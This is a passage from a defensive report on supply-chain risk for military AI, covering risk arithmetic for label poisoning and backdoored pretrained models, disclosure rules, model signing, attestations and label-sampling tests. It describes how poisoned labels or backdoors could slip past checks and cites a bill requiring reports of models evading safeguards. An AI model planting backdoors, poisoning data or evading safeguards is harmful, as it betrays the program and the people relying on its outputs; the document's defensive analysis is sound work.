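Adversaries also react to what a program does, which NIST calls threat shifting. It notes that sophisticated attackers tend to take the path of least resistance. If the office starts vetting the labeler's workers, an intelligence service may turn to the subcontractor instead. The labeler's figure would then fall from 5% to perhaps 2%, but the total might not fall. When an office lowers the score of a visible stage, it should therefore consider raising the scores of the hidden ones.

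### When programs share a supplier

As with the ten programs that shared one labeler, a common-cause compromise mainly affects the chance that programs fail together. If two programs each have a 3% chance of fielding a model with a backdoor, the chance that both do is 0.09% if their models are unrelated, but 3% if they use the same model and all the risk comes from it.

Most programs fall between these cases, because they share some suppliers but not others. Let c be the chance that a shared component fails and r the chance that a program fails for reasons of its own. Then

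chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × r²

Suppose the shared model contributes 1 percentage point of each program's 3% risk, and the program's own stages contribute about 2 points. The chance that both programs fail is then about 1.04%, nearly 12 times what it would be if they were independent. Almost all of that joint risk comes from the shared model, even though the model contributes only a third of each program's risk.

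A risk list that covers one program can't show this, because each office sees the same 3% whether or not another program uses the model. NIST notes that when several risks occur at once, the total harm may exceed the worst case for any single risk. Somebody above the programs therefore has to list the shared components and score each one once, counting the consequences for every program that uses it. The Department of Defense tells programs to include risks that cross program boundaries, citing government equipment developed for several programs as a typical example.

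There is little public data on which defense programs share suppliers, but a model of the banking system gives some idea of the pattern. In *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, Leytes (2026) simulated attacks on 60 AI vendors that serve 220 banks. The largest vendor served 194 of them. An attack that compromised one of the most important vendors impaired operations at an average of about 128 banks at the worst point, compared with about 27 for an attack that compromised ten minor vendors at once. Doubling the repair time after an attack on a top vendor raised the average from 128 to 152.

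The simulation's vendors and banks are invented, and Leytes warns against reading any of the numbers as a forecast for a real institution. Much of the spread comes from assuming that a compromise can jump from one vendor to any other that serves the same bank, and the average vendor shares customers with about 41 others. That assumption doesn't fit a defense program, because a labeler and a model supplier don't infect each other merely by working for the same army. The simulation also gives outages, backdoors and data theft the same effect on the banks, although backdoors are much harder to notice.

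The comparison still helps a program office decide what to record. The office should know how many other programs use each supplier, and how long it would take to find and replace a compromised model in all of them. That time affects the consequence rather than the likelihood, and it is much easier to estimate.

### What a single score hides

Risk lists often require one level for each risk, so an official who doesn't know the level enters a default. If the official leaves the undisclosed subcontractor out, the total in the example stays at 10.6%. If the official enters "not likely" and the office uses 10%, near the middle of that row on the Department's grid, the total is 19.5%. If the official treats "medium" as the neutral choice and uses 50%, the total is 55.3%. All three totals come from the same lack of information, but a reader who sees only the total can't tell that the subcontractor's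 likelihood was unknown.

Default scores also affect what suppliers disclose. If a program treats an unknown subcontractor as low risk, a labeler that uses an open crowd gets a better score by not saying so. A default of "medium" has a similar effect when an honest answer would lead to "high". If the program instead records the full range of possible scores and plans for the upper end, the supplier has a reason to answer, at least if the answer would show a lower risk.

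Double counting can also inflate the total. The prime contractor and the program office may each list the risk of false labels from the labeler, under different names, and each give it a 5% chance. If someone merges the lists and treats these entries as separate risks, the total rises from 10.6% to 15.1%, although nothing about the detector has changed. NIST notes that several sources can cause the same event, so two entries can look different and still overlap. A program can avoid double counting by keeping one entry for each event at each stage, with one person responsible for it.

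The opposite mistake is to count a check that nobody performs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that false launcher labels enter the dataset, and that either the labeler or the prime could catch the problem 80% of the time with a careful check. The labeler skips the check because it expects the prime to inspect the labels, and the prime skips it because the labeler has a quality team. Each records a 2% risk because it counts on the other's check, but the real risk is 10%. Two independent checks would have reduced it to 0.4%.

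An office should lower a likelihood score because of a check only if it knows who did the check and when, and has seen the result. The Department of Defense describes a related mistake, in which programs list work they had already planned as if it reduced a risk. It also warns that a program can't fully transfer performance risk by contract, because the government still needs the product.

### The case for and against numbers

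The main objection to this arithmetic is that it looks more exact than it is. There is no public record of how often adversaries corrupt military training data through a supplier, so the labeler's 5% would be a judgment even in a real program. The Department of Defense tells programs to avoid fractional levels such as 2.4 because they suggest more accuracy than the assessment has. NIST says numbers lose much of their rigor when subjective judgments are buried inside them. The Department of the Navy's *Risk Management Guide* (2026) describes risk assessment as a qualitative process that relies partly on the commander's judgment, with numbers for probability and severity when relevant.

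Verbal ratings depend on the same judgments, though, and make them harder to see. On NIST's scale, two officials could agree that an attack is "moderate" when one would score it 25 and the other 75. NIST acknowledges that different experts may reach very different results with verbal levels unless each level is clearly defined. Verbal ratings are also hard to combine, since four "lows" and an "unknown" have no obvious total. With numbers, someone who disagrees with the 10.6% can find the figure behind it and change it.

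Ranges remove some of the false precision, and NIST suggests them as one way to communicate uncertainty. Both ends of a range are still guesses, so each should come with a reason that other people can dispute. The width of a range is useful information, even if an answer like "between 5% and 31%" seems too vague to act on. In the example, most of the width comes from one company, and the office can ask about that company.

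A likelihood range stops being useful when nobody can defend an upper limit. If an unknown developer supplies a very large language model and no scanner works at that size, the defensible range for the likelihood of a backdoor might run from almost 0 to almost 100%. The office should then decide based on the consequences of a backdoor. It could choose another supplier, or use the model only where an analyst also reads the original documents.

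For most other stages, it is probably best to calculate with ranges and report in words. A commander may only need to hear that the risk is moderate and mostly due to an unknown subcontractor. The range and the reasons for it should be in the file for anyone who wants to check.

### Finding the fact that would change the ranking

A program office can't investigate everything, so it should look for the missing fact that would make the most difference. It can do this by changing one estimate at a time, from the bottom of its range to the top, and seeing how far the total moves. The next table shows this with invented ranges. The first four rows leave out the subcontractor.

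| Stage | Estimate | Range | A fact that would narrow it | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime contractor | 2% | 1–3% | Who can change the weights before delivery | 9.7–11.5% |
| Labeler | 5% | 2–8% | Whether a second person approves each label | 7.8–13.4% |
| Pretrained model | 3% | 1–4% | Whether the file came from the original developer | 8.8–11.5% |
| Government data | 1% | 0.5–1.5% | When the office computed the hashes | 10.1–11.0% |
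| Undisclosed subcontractor | None | 0–20% | Whether it exists and can edit labels | 10.6–28.5% |

If the office has time for only one question, it should ask the labeler who else does the work. The answer could change the total by about 18 percentage points and put the subcontractor anywhere from first to last in the ranking. The question about the date of the hashes can wait, because any answer would change the total by less than one point and leave government data at the bottom of the known stages.

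These figures cover only the chance of compromise, so the office still has to estimate how likely each compromise is to cause harm. Suppose 40% of false-label attacks would get past all the later checks, compared with 90% of backdoors in the pretrained model. The chance of harm is then 5% × 0.4, or 2%, for the labeler and 3% × 0.9, or 2.7%, for the model. The model now ranks above the labeler, although an adversary is less likely to compromise it.

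The 40% is uncertain too, but the office only needs to know whether more than 54% of false-label attacks would get through. Above that, the labeler would rank first again, since 5% × 0.54 is 2.7%. The office could estimate the share by adding a known number of false launcher labels to a copy of the dataset and counting how many its checks catch. If they catch 80%, the model stays first even if the true catch rate is somewhat lower. A clever attacker would choose labels that are harder to spot, so a result close to the threshold shouldn't decide the ranking.

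The same calculation makes the subcontractor easier to judge. If its false labels would face the same checks, it would outrank the model only if its chance of compromise were above about 7%, because 7% × 0.4 is roughly 2.7%. The office can stop debating whether that chance is 3% or 5%, since neither would change the ranking. It only needs to know whether the subcontractor looks more like a small vetted team or an open crowd.

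A threshold can also help decide whether a safeguard is worth its price. The Department of Defense suggests multiplying a risk's likelihood by its cost and comparing the result with the cost of reducing the risk. Suppose replacing a corrupted detector would cost $10 million, and paying a second company $1 million to relabel everything would remove the risk from the subcontractor. The relabeling would pay for itself if that risk was above 10%. The subcontractor's range runs from 0 to 20%, so the office can't tell yet and would do better to start with a few phone calls to find out who the subcontractor is.

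However, money is a poor measure of some harms. The Department advises programs to prioritize risks to critical requirements, even when reducing them gives a lower financial return. A detector that misses launchers could lead to deaths as well as a $10 million loss, which would justify relabeling at a much lower probability. If the labeler refuses to say who does the work, the office should keep the 20% in its calculations and choose safeguards on that basis.

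## What can suppliers be made to disclose, and what do the disclosures prove?

A labeling company has to tell a program office who does its work only if a law or contract requires it. Under US rules, defense suppliers must already protect information and report break-ins, but they have to disclose much less about how they made a dataset or model. Members of Congress made several proposals in 2026 to change this.

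### Cybersecurity clauses and CMMC

NGA's published contract language requires suppliers to report a cyber incident within 72 hours, a typical example of what defense suppliers must now disclose. The government has no contract with companies below the first tier, so it relies on flow-down clauses to pass such duties to them. If one company leaves the clause out of its subcontracts, the duty doesn't reach the companies below it.

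The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Department of Defense's system for checking that contractors follow its security rules. The Department finalized it in autumn 2025. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell, describes it as a single assessment model for contractors that handle certain categories of regulated data.

The CMMC requirements for a labeler therefore depend on the data. A company that labels restricted aerial photographs needs one of the more demanding assessments. A company that labels published photographs handles no controlled information, but its labels may still fall under the lowest of CMMC's three levels, which covers information that a contractor generates for the government and doesn't intend to publish. At that level, the company assesses itself against a short list of basic safeguards.

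A good CMMC result makes it less likely that an intruder can open or edit the label files, but it is not evidence that the labels are correct.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported in September that the Department was reviewing contractors' comments before revising the CMMC program.

### Sections 1512 and 1513

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, has two sections on the security of military AI. Section 1512 applies to the Department of Defense itself. According to AGORA's online copy, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the secretary of defense had until June 16, 2026 (180 days) to put a Department-wide AI security policy in place. The policy must address threats including malicious code in model files, tampering, leaks and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing and auditing.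 The secretary also had to report to Congress by August 31 on gaps in the Department's defenses.

Section 1512 gives suppliers no duties, though the policy may lead program offices to ask them more questions. But under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the secretary must write a security framework that covers insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft, and then change DFARS, the defense purchasing rules, or take similar action to make contractors follow it.

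Two definitions determine whether a labeler would have to comply. Covered technology includes any data used to develop an AI system that the Department acquires, whether or not the data is sensitive, so published photographs and their labels would count. But a covered entity must have its own contract or agreement with the Department to develop, deploy, store or host such technology. Enabled Intelligence, which labels images for NGA under Sequoia, would probably be a covered entity if labeling counts as development. The labeler in the vehicle-detector example has a contract only with the prime, so the definition does not clearly include it. The Department could extend the requirements to such subcontractors with a flow-down clause when it writes the contract rules.

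It is unclear whether the Department issued the Section 1512 policy on time, or at all. The Section 1513 framework has no deadline. Crowell points out that the law required only a status update by June 16, 2026. Crowell also notes that CMMC, which began with the fiscal year 2020 authorization act, took years to finish. If the AI rules take as long, suppliers won't face them until about 2031.

A program office can already ask for more in its own contracts. The joint guidance from eight countries, in the edition from New Zealand's NCSC, advises organizations to identify every supplier and subcontractor and to require an AI bill of materials. It also recommends making sure that direct and indirect suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them. For each risk, the guidance includes a question to ask the vendor, such as how the vendor makes sure nobody has tampered with its training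 data. The guidance is only advice, so a supplier can decline to answer unless the contract requires it.

### What an AI bill of materials would list

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and suppliers in an AI system. It is most useful in an emergency. If someone finds a backdoor in a popular model, an official can search these lists for every program that uses the model instead of calling each office.

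In June 2026, Representative Bynum of Oregon drafted an amendment to the next year's defense authorization act that would require such lists from contractors (Bynum, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The Department could not sign, renew or extend a contract for goods or services that use AI until the contractor had submitted a bill of materials to the Department's chief AI officer. The contractor would then have to be able to deliver an updated bill of materials within 48 hours of a request.

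For each model, the bill would give the supplier, version, origin, lineage and an integrity reference (a value, such as a hash, for checking that the file is unchanged). It would also list hardware, user accounts, access permissions, and software libraries and their dependencies. Each dataset has 12 fields: name, version or date, location, integrity reference, sensitivity, license, supplier, creator, origin, lineage, country of origin and processing history.

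None of these fields asks for individual labelers or quality checks. The amendment also does not define "creator", "lineage" or "processing history", so a contractor could tell the truth and still reveal very little. For the vehicle detector, with invented details, two truthful bills might differ like this:

| Field | A truthful answer that reveals little | A more useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | US government | US government for the photographs, the labeling firm for the labels |
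| Creator | US government | Aircraft crews for the photographs, the labeling firm and one subcontractor for the labels |
| Lineage | First version | Photographs from 14 flights, labels made under the third edition of the instructions |
| Country of origin | United States | United States for the photographs, United States and Kenya for the labels |
| Processing history | Cropped, labeled and checked | Cropped by the prime, labeled by 40 people, with a second person checking 10% of the labels |

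The amendment comes closest to naming labelers in its section on software, which calls for audit trails that show who modified a component, when and why. If a label file counts as a component, the trail could identify each worker who changed a label. But the surrounding items concern access to the AI system, so a contractor could reasonably read the requirement as covering only the finished model and its software. A program office that wants information about labelers would have to ask for it separately.

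Under the amendment, the 48-hour period would start when the Department requests a bill, even if the supply chain had changed earlier. A bill written when Enabled Intelligence won Sequoia could therefore have omitted Seekr, its later subcontractor, until the Department requested a new one.

The prime contractor would also need information from other companies to complete the bill. The amendment covers the data behind pretrained models, but it has no flow-down clause requiring a model's developer to answer the prime's questions. If a developer refused to name its labeling services, as Amazon, Google and Meta did in 2025, the Department would have to accept a vague entry or give up the model.

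The amendment apparently never received a vote. House members filed more than 1,300 amendments, and the House allowed votes on 320, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The alphabetical part of the House Rules Committee's list has no entry for Bynum. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a separate version from the Senate Armed Services Committee, so Congress still had a chance to add a similar requirement.

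The House did allow a vote on a narrower disclosure rule. It would give contractors critical to military operations 72 hours to report any Chinese-linked hardware, software or firmware they discover on covered networks.

### The Senate bill on large AI contractors

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks (R) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D) proposed disclosure rules for the Department's largest AI suppliers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill covers companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. These companies would have to describe their security practices and say who has access to their models' weights and training. They would also have to report suspected sabotage and any cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took worrying actions on its own.

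A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability. The seven days begin when the company discovers that the problem is material, so a slow internal review could delay the report without breaking the rule. Every 90 days, the company would have to certify that its disclosures to the Department were still accurate and complete. This improves on the Bynum amendment, under which an outdated bill could go unnoticed indefinitely.

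The bill also calls for voluntary security guidance. A House amendment from June proposed similar guidance on insider threats and espionage (House Rules Committee, 2026).

The $100 million threshold spares small companies but leaves out many suppliers in this chain. Clarifai's Maven contract was worth $7 million, so the bill's deadlines would not have applied to its reported breach. A second-tier labeler has no deal with the Department.

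The table compares how each measure would treat a second-tier labeler that works only with published photographs.

| Measure | Status | Does it reach this labeler? | Would it reveal how the firm checks labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | In force, under revision | At the lowest level, if the prime passes the duty on | No |
| Section 1512 | Law, policy due June 2026 | No, it applies to the Department | No |
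| Section 1513 | Law, contract rules still to come | Not plainly, but the rules could include it | Depends on the framework |
| Eight-nation guidance | Advice | Only through a contract | Yes, if the buyer asks |
| Bynum amendment | Apparently never voted on | Indirectly, through the prime's bill of materials | Only if the contractor volunteers it |
| Senate bill | Proposed October 2026 | No | No |

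### What a signature on a model proves

A supplier's answers are more useful if the customer can connect them to a particular file, which digital signatures make possible. Before signing a pretrained model, the supplier hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the file names and hashes. The supplier then hashes the list to get a single number that represents the whole folder.

The next step uses a pair of keys. The supplier keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to its customers. In RSA, one of the standard methods, the private key is a number d and the public key is a pair of numbers, e and n. In simplified form, the supplier computes the signature s, and the customer checks it, as follows:

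s = hᵈ mod n

h = sᵉ mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. In a toy example, n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. If h is 4, the signature is the remainder when 4⁷, or 16,384, is divided by 33, which is 16. To check the signature, the customer cubes 16 to get 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the h that the customer computed from the downloaded files, so the signature is valid.

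If an intruder changes one weight, the files will produce a different h, say 9, but the signature will still give 4. The intruder can't make a signature that gives 9 without d. Anyone could work out d from an n as small as 33, so real keys use an n hundreds of digits long.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, not that the files were sound when signed. An intruder who steals the key or takes over the computer that signs releases can validly sign a backdoored model.

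A signature also protects only the files on the list. If the supplier signs the weights file alone, an intruder can still change the Python code that comes with it. The prime should therefore reject any folder that contains an unlisted file. It should also get the public key through the contract, because an intruder who can replace a model on a download page may be able to replace a key posted there too.

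The timing of signatures also matters. During training, engineers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, which different teams may store and use. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing each checkpoint and verifying it before the next training stage. Otherwise, an insider could alter a stored checkpoint, and the final signature would cover the altered result.

The Coalition also wants a tamper-proof record of how heavily training draws on each source. In its example, 80% of the text comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone could weaken the vehicle detector by changing these proportions, without altering any images or labels. If the training program used launcher images one-tenth as often as before, every file in the dataset would still match its hash, but the detector might learn to recognize launchers poorly.

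### What attestations add

The model supplier's signature no longer applies once the prime fine-tunes or compresses the model, because the weights have changed. The test team then needs a way to connect the finished detector to the files it came from. Attestations can do this. An attestation is a signed statement by a party about how it produced or handled something, and it can identify each input and output by its hash. For the vehicle detector, the statements might look like this:

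| Who signs | Inputs | Output | A claim that the hashes can't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program office | None | Photographs | The aircraft took them on the stated dates |
| Labeler | Photographs | Label file | Two people approved each label |
| Model supplier | Its own training data | Starting weights | The data contained no known poisoned files |
| Prime contractor | Photographs, label file, starting weights, training code | Detector | It used no other data |
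| Test team | Detector, test images | Test results | The developer had never seen the test images |

The test team can work backward from the detector. The detector's hash should match the output hash in the prime's statement, and the label file's hash in that statement should match the output hash in the labeler's statement. If the two label hashes differ, someone changed the labels after delivery. The change may be an honest correction that nobody recorded, but the team now knows to ask what happened to the file between its delivery and the prime's use of it.

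The last column still depends on trust, although the government can test some of the claims. For example, it could have an independent engineer retrain the detector from the declared files and compare the result with the prime's detector. Retraining a small detector takes relatively little compute. The weights may not match exactly, because training usually involves some randomness, but the two detectors should behave alike. If only the prime's version mislabels launchers with a shape on the roof, the prime may have used something it did not declare. Retraining would not reveal false labels in the declared files, since both detectors would learn from them.

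How much an untested claim should reassure a program office depends on whether a compromised supplier would make the same claim. If p is the chance that a supplier is compromised before it answers, the chance afterward is

p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × s)

where c is the chance that a compromised supplier would give this evidence and s is the chance that a sound one would. Suppose that p is 5%, as in the earlier estimate for the labeler. The office asks the labeler to sign a statement that its labels are free of tampering. With invented figures, 99% of sound firms would sign it, and so would 95% of compromised ones, either to hide the problem or because managers don't know about it. A signed statement then lowers the chance of compromise only from 5% to 4.8%.

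The office can learn more from a hidden test. If 95% of sound firms would pass a test on launcher images but only 30% of compromised firms would, a pass lowers the chance that a firm is compromised to 1.6%. In this example, a refusal to sign would also be more informative than a signature. Only 1% of sound firms would refuse, compared with 5% of compromised ones, so a refusal would raise that chance to about 21%. In practice, many honest firms might refuse for legal or commercial reasons, which would make a refusal much weaker evidence of compromise.

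Specific statements are more useful than general ones because an auditor can check them. For example, a supplier could state that two people approved each launcher label and give their employee numbers. A company also takes a legal risk if it knowingly signs a false statement to the government, which may deter a manager from exaggerating but is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence officer.

### Sharing evidence without full disclosure

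A labeler may have good reasons not to give the prime a list of its workers. The prime could hire them away, and an enemy who stole the list could try to recruit them. The labeler can instead show its records to a neutral assessor, who answers only the questions that both companies have agreed on. CMMC already uses outside assessors for some contractors, and the Coalition for Secure AI argues that good provenance records for training, validation and fine-tuning data would make third-party audits possible.

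Suppose the prime wants to know whether a second person approved every launcher label. If the assessor picks 200 launcher labels at random and finds a second approval for all of them, the prime can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of launcher labels lack one, without seeing any worker's name. The result holds only if the assessor chooses the labels, because a compromised firm would choose its best ones. It doesn't cover labels the firm produces after the visit. If many labelers use the same assessor, a breach there could expose all of them.

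Sealed records suit information that the government will need only if something goes wrong. At delivery, the labeler prepares a file that shows who labeled and approved each image, but gives the program office only the file's hash. If the detector later fails in a suspicious way, the labeler gives the office the file. The office hashes it, and a match with the hash received at delivery proves that nobody has changed the record since then.

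The labeler should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an official who knew that one of 100 workers had labeled a certain image could hash all 100 possible records and see which one matched. The labeler can also prove that a record belongs to the sealed set without revealing the whole set. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which it gives to the office. If the set has a million records, the labeler needs to reveal only the record in question and 20 hashes.

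A sealed record can still be false, because a firm could invent the approvals before computing the hash. The firm could also claim to have lost the file, so the contract should require an independent company to hold an encrypted copy. The contract should specify who can order the seal opened and how quickly. Without such terms, the parties might argue about access for months while the detector remained in use.

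Companies can share their assumptions about one another even more easily. Each writes down what it expects its neighbors in the supply chain to do. The labeler and the prime would then notice if each was leaving the inspection of launcher labels to the other. A model supplier might write that its backdoor scan applies only to the uncompressed model, so the prime would know to repeat the scan after compression. None of this requires revealing trade secrets.

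New Zealand's NCSC recommends discussing security with suppliers early and setting out shared responsibilities in the contract. This is probably the best place for a program to start, because it takes a few hours and can expose a missing check before work begins. It only protects against misunderstandings, because a compromised supplier can write whatever the other party wants to read.

### What disclosure costs

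Paperwork costs small suppliers a larger share of their contract revenue. If preparing and maintaining a bill of materials cost $150,000 (an invented figure), that would be about 0.6% of Scale's $24 million bridge contract and 2% of Clarifai's $7 million contract, but more than half of the $287,500 that Appen received for its three subcontracts on the language interpreter. A company that small might stop taking defense work. Programs would then have to share the remaining suppliers, which would make a common-cause compromise more serious.

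The Bynum amendment has no minimum contract size and no exemption for small companies. It would have required a cost estimate for adding bills of materials to the Department's software purchasing rules, but not until a year after becoming law. Section 1513 is more cautious, requiring the Department to tailor its security rules to each company's task and to weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. For a small labeler, a program might ask only who did the work and where, who approved the labels, what changed after approval, and what the final file's hash is. Those answers would fit on one page and reveal more about the labels than most of the amendment's 12 fields.

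Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosure for model developers than for labelers. A developer's choice of training data can be a large part of its advantage, and disclosing the full lineage would help a competitor copy it. A developer could reasonably share these details with a government official or a neutral assessor, but not with a prime contractor that builds its own models. But the name of a labeling subcontractor is usually a much smaller secret, and a program office can't properly estimate the risk without it.

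A complete set of bills would also be valuable to an attacker. Under the Bynum amendment, each bill would list the datasets' location, the exact software versions, the accounts and credentials the system uses, and the settings of its safety filters. A thief who stole the bills for every program could find which programs run a library with a known flaw and which supplier the most programs share. The Department needs the same information about shared suppliers to prevent a common-cause compromise.

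The amendment calls for guidance on storing the bills of materials, with strict access controls and central repositories to prevent tampering. Central storage makes it easier to protect the bills from changes but increases the damage from a leak. Replacing component names with hashes would help very little, because a thief could hash the names of popular libraries and look for matches.

It would be safer to leave passwords and filter settings out of the bills and keep detailed records with each program. The central office could hold a short index of suppliers, models and software versions. Most officials could ask only narrow questions, such as which programs use a certain model, and the system would log each request. A few people would still need to see the whole index to find suppliers that many programs share, so the Department would have to vet and monitor those people as carefully as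 anyone with access to the models.

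## Which checks should a test team carry out first?

A test team can't test every assumption in the threat model before delivery, so it needs to prioritize. The trust records are a good place to start. The team can write beside each assumption what observation would disprove it, who could make it, and what the program would then do differently.

### What the Department of Defense asks of testers

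The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the rules for operational testing, in which users try a system under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which measures how well a system survives attack. Live-fire tests of AI systems must include data poisoning, and test plans must allow for both malicious and accidental poisoning. These rules concentrate on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, so they suit the vehicle detector. They do not yet apply to generative AI, such as a language model that summarizes captured documents.

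The Department of Defense's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) covers cybersecurity testing during development for all of the Department's systems. It says testers should consider poisoning of both training data and model parameters. Supply chain tests should focus on the parts and suppliers that could do the most damage to the mission and that an adversary could easily reach. Testers should also obtain the provenance of the system's parts, but only "if possible". Each program still has to decide how many labels to check and what result counts as a failure.

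*Assessing DoD Mission Resilience*, by Department cybersecurity official Standard (2025), shows how such priorities might look for a fictional emergency-vehicle system. Analysts rate each entry point from 1 to 5 for technical feasibility and for the adversary's ability. The suppliers of two components get 5 on both scales. A USB port gets 4 for the adversary's ability but only 1 for feasibility, because it is filled with epoxy. The testers therefore give priority to the suppliers' software updates. The guidebook that Standard presents has an appendix on supply chains, and in July 2025 the Department planned a separate one on AI for that August.

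According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), ordinary test plans tend to make a machine learning model look more predictable than it is. Testers usually try selected conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them, but a model may fail abruptly in between. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers use each result to choose the next input, moving toward conditions where the model does badly.

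### When testers get the data, labels and weights

Testers' access depends mostly on contract terms, so testers need to be involved before the program signs any contract. The Department of Defense's cyber testing manual requires a program to form a cyber working group before it makes any contractual commitment or releases its first request for proposals. The group works with the contracting officer on contract terms, including physical access to suppliers' development environments and delivery of data about the supply chain.

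The Department of Defense's operational testing manual makes the program manager responsible for giving testers the training data, its metadata and the trained models. For the vehicle detector, the training data includes the labels. Testers also help write contract terms for access to the developer's computing environment, training methods and weights.

A prime contractor can give the test team only what its suppliers have given it. If the labeler's subcontract doesn't require a record of who made each label, the team may receive every label and still be unable to trace any of them to a worker. Similarly, the prime can't provide the data used to train a commercial pretrained model if the vendor never supplied it. Before the prime signs its subcontracts, the team should therefore ask for the label file as the labeler delivered it, the record of who changed it, the unmodified starting weights,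 and the training code.

Under the operational testing manual, developers and testers share one set of test images so that both measure the model in the same way. Testers keep a second set to themselves, which must contain no images from the other sets and should include conditions that the training data did not cover.

### A rule for choosing checks

A test team should prefer checks that could change a decision, cost little, and do not rely on the party being checked. A simple calculation combines the first two:

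value of a check = chance that it changes the decision for the better × loss avoided − cost

Suppose a scan of the pretrained model costs $5,000 in staff time and has a 1% chance of leading the program to replace a backdoored model that would have caused $10 million in losses. The scan's expected net benefit is $100,000 − $5,000, or $95,000. These figures are invented, and a fuller calculation would also subtract the cost of false alarms. If the program would use the same model whatever the scan found, the $100,000 benefit would be zero and the scan would waste $5,000.

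A check is more likely to produce a useful result if it is independent of the party being checked. A quality test that a labeler runs on its own work may expose honest mistakes but has almost no chance of exposing a compromise.

Under this rule, a team may run only the easiest checks and stop there. It can guard against this by writing down, before the test, which results would lead it to return the labels. For example, it could check the labels on 100 launchers that the government has already identified by other means, and return the labels if more than 10 are wrong. A labeler that gets 5% of launchers wrong would fail this test about 1% of the time, and one that gets 20% wrong would pass it less than 1% of the time.

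For the vehicle detector, the order might be as follows. The costs are invented.

| Order | Check | Cost | Decision it could change | Whose word or work the team relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask the labeler for missing subcontractor names | 2 hours | Whether to restrict or recheck part of the labeling | The labeler |
| 2 | Scan the pretrained model, before and after fine-tuning | 1 day | Whether to replace the model | The scanner's designers |
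| 3 | Run a label audit | 2 days | Which labels people should review | The developer of the public encoder |
| 4 | Have someone else label a sample again | 2 weeks | Whether to accept the labels | The second labeler |
| 5 | Retrain without one supplier's data | 3 weeks | Whether to stop using that supplier's data | Whoever does the retraining |

The test team should ask for the names first, even though it must rely on the labeler for the answer. Asking takes almost no effort, and the undisclosed subcontractor accounted for most of the width of the likelihood range. The team can partly verify the answer by comparing it with invoices and with the accounts that opened the label files.

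The scan comes next because good scanners exist for object detectors, and replacing a suspicious model is easy before the prime contractor has built on it.

The audit ranks above re-labeling only because it makes re-labeling more efficient by suggesting which labels people should check. The team should not rely on the audit alone. If the team could do only one of the two, re-labeling would be the better choice, because a person can identify the vehicle.

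The second labeler should not see the original labels, because people tend to agree with an answer already on the screen. A third person should then review any disagreements, because two labelers who are each right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes will disagree on nearly 10% of vehicles even without sabotage.

Retraining without a supplier's labels comes last because it is slow and, in this example, may be impossible. One firm supplied all the labels, so removing its work would leave nothing to train on. The check becomes useful if the firm's subcontractor labeled a separate part of the dataset, or if the team is already trying to explain a fault.

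### How many labels to check

A random sample is the simplest check on labels. Suppose a share f of the labels is bad and the reviewer always recognizes a bad one. Each check then misses with probability 1 − f, and n random checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad label is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of bad labels | Chance that 100 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
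|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | 99 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

If a fraction f of the labels are wrong, a test team needs to check roughly 3/f randomly chosen labels to have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The size of the dataset hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 100 checks are about as informative for 50,000 labels as for 5 million.

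Reviewers also miss some bad labels. If they recognize only 80% of them, f in the formula falls from 3% to 2.4%, and the team needs 124 checks instead of 99. If a reviewer can't tell a netted launcher from a truck at all, more checks of netted launchers won't help.

The 3% in the first row is the share of labels that the FLIP attack changed in the experiments on everyday photographs. At that share, 100 random checks would probably find at least one false label. An attacker who wants to hide a few dozen launchers needs far fewer false labels. If 60 of 60,000 labels (0.1%) are false, 100 random checks will probably miss them all.

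### Sampling where a false label would do the most harm

A team can improve these odds by focusing its checks on the classes that matter most. In the attack that made trucks look like deer, about a quarter of the truck pictures had false labels. Ten random truck pictures would therefore have about a 95% chance of including at least one false label. A random sample from the whole dataset would need about 100 pictures for the same chance.

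The same principle applies to automated audits. Dey and Islam tested SPECTRE, an older defense, on dog images falsely labeled "cat". Removing the 2,728 most suspicious images from the whole dataset caught 23% of the false labels, while removing the same number from only the images labeled "cat" caught about 80%. A real customer would not know which class an attacker had chosen, but a military program does know which vehicles it must not miss.

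To apply this to launchers, the team has to search the boxes labeled "truck", because a reviewer could check every box labeled "launcher" and never see a launcher that someone has labeled "truck".

Suppose the dataset has 24,000 boxes labeled "truck", of which 60 (0.25%) really contain launchers. Reviewers would need about 1,200 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one. Suppose other intelligence also shows which sites have missile units, and those sites account for 600 of the "truck" boxes, including 45 of the mislabeled ones. At those sites, 7.5% of the "truck" labels are wrong, so 39 random checks give the same chance. Reviewers should also label some photographs of those sites from scratch, since a deleted box leaves no label to check.

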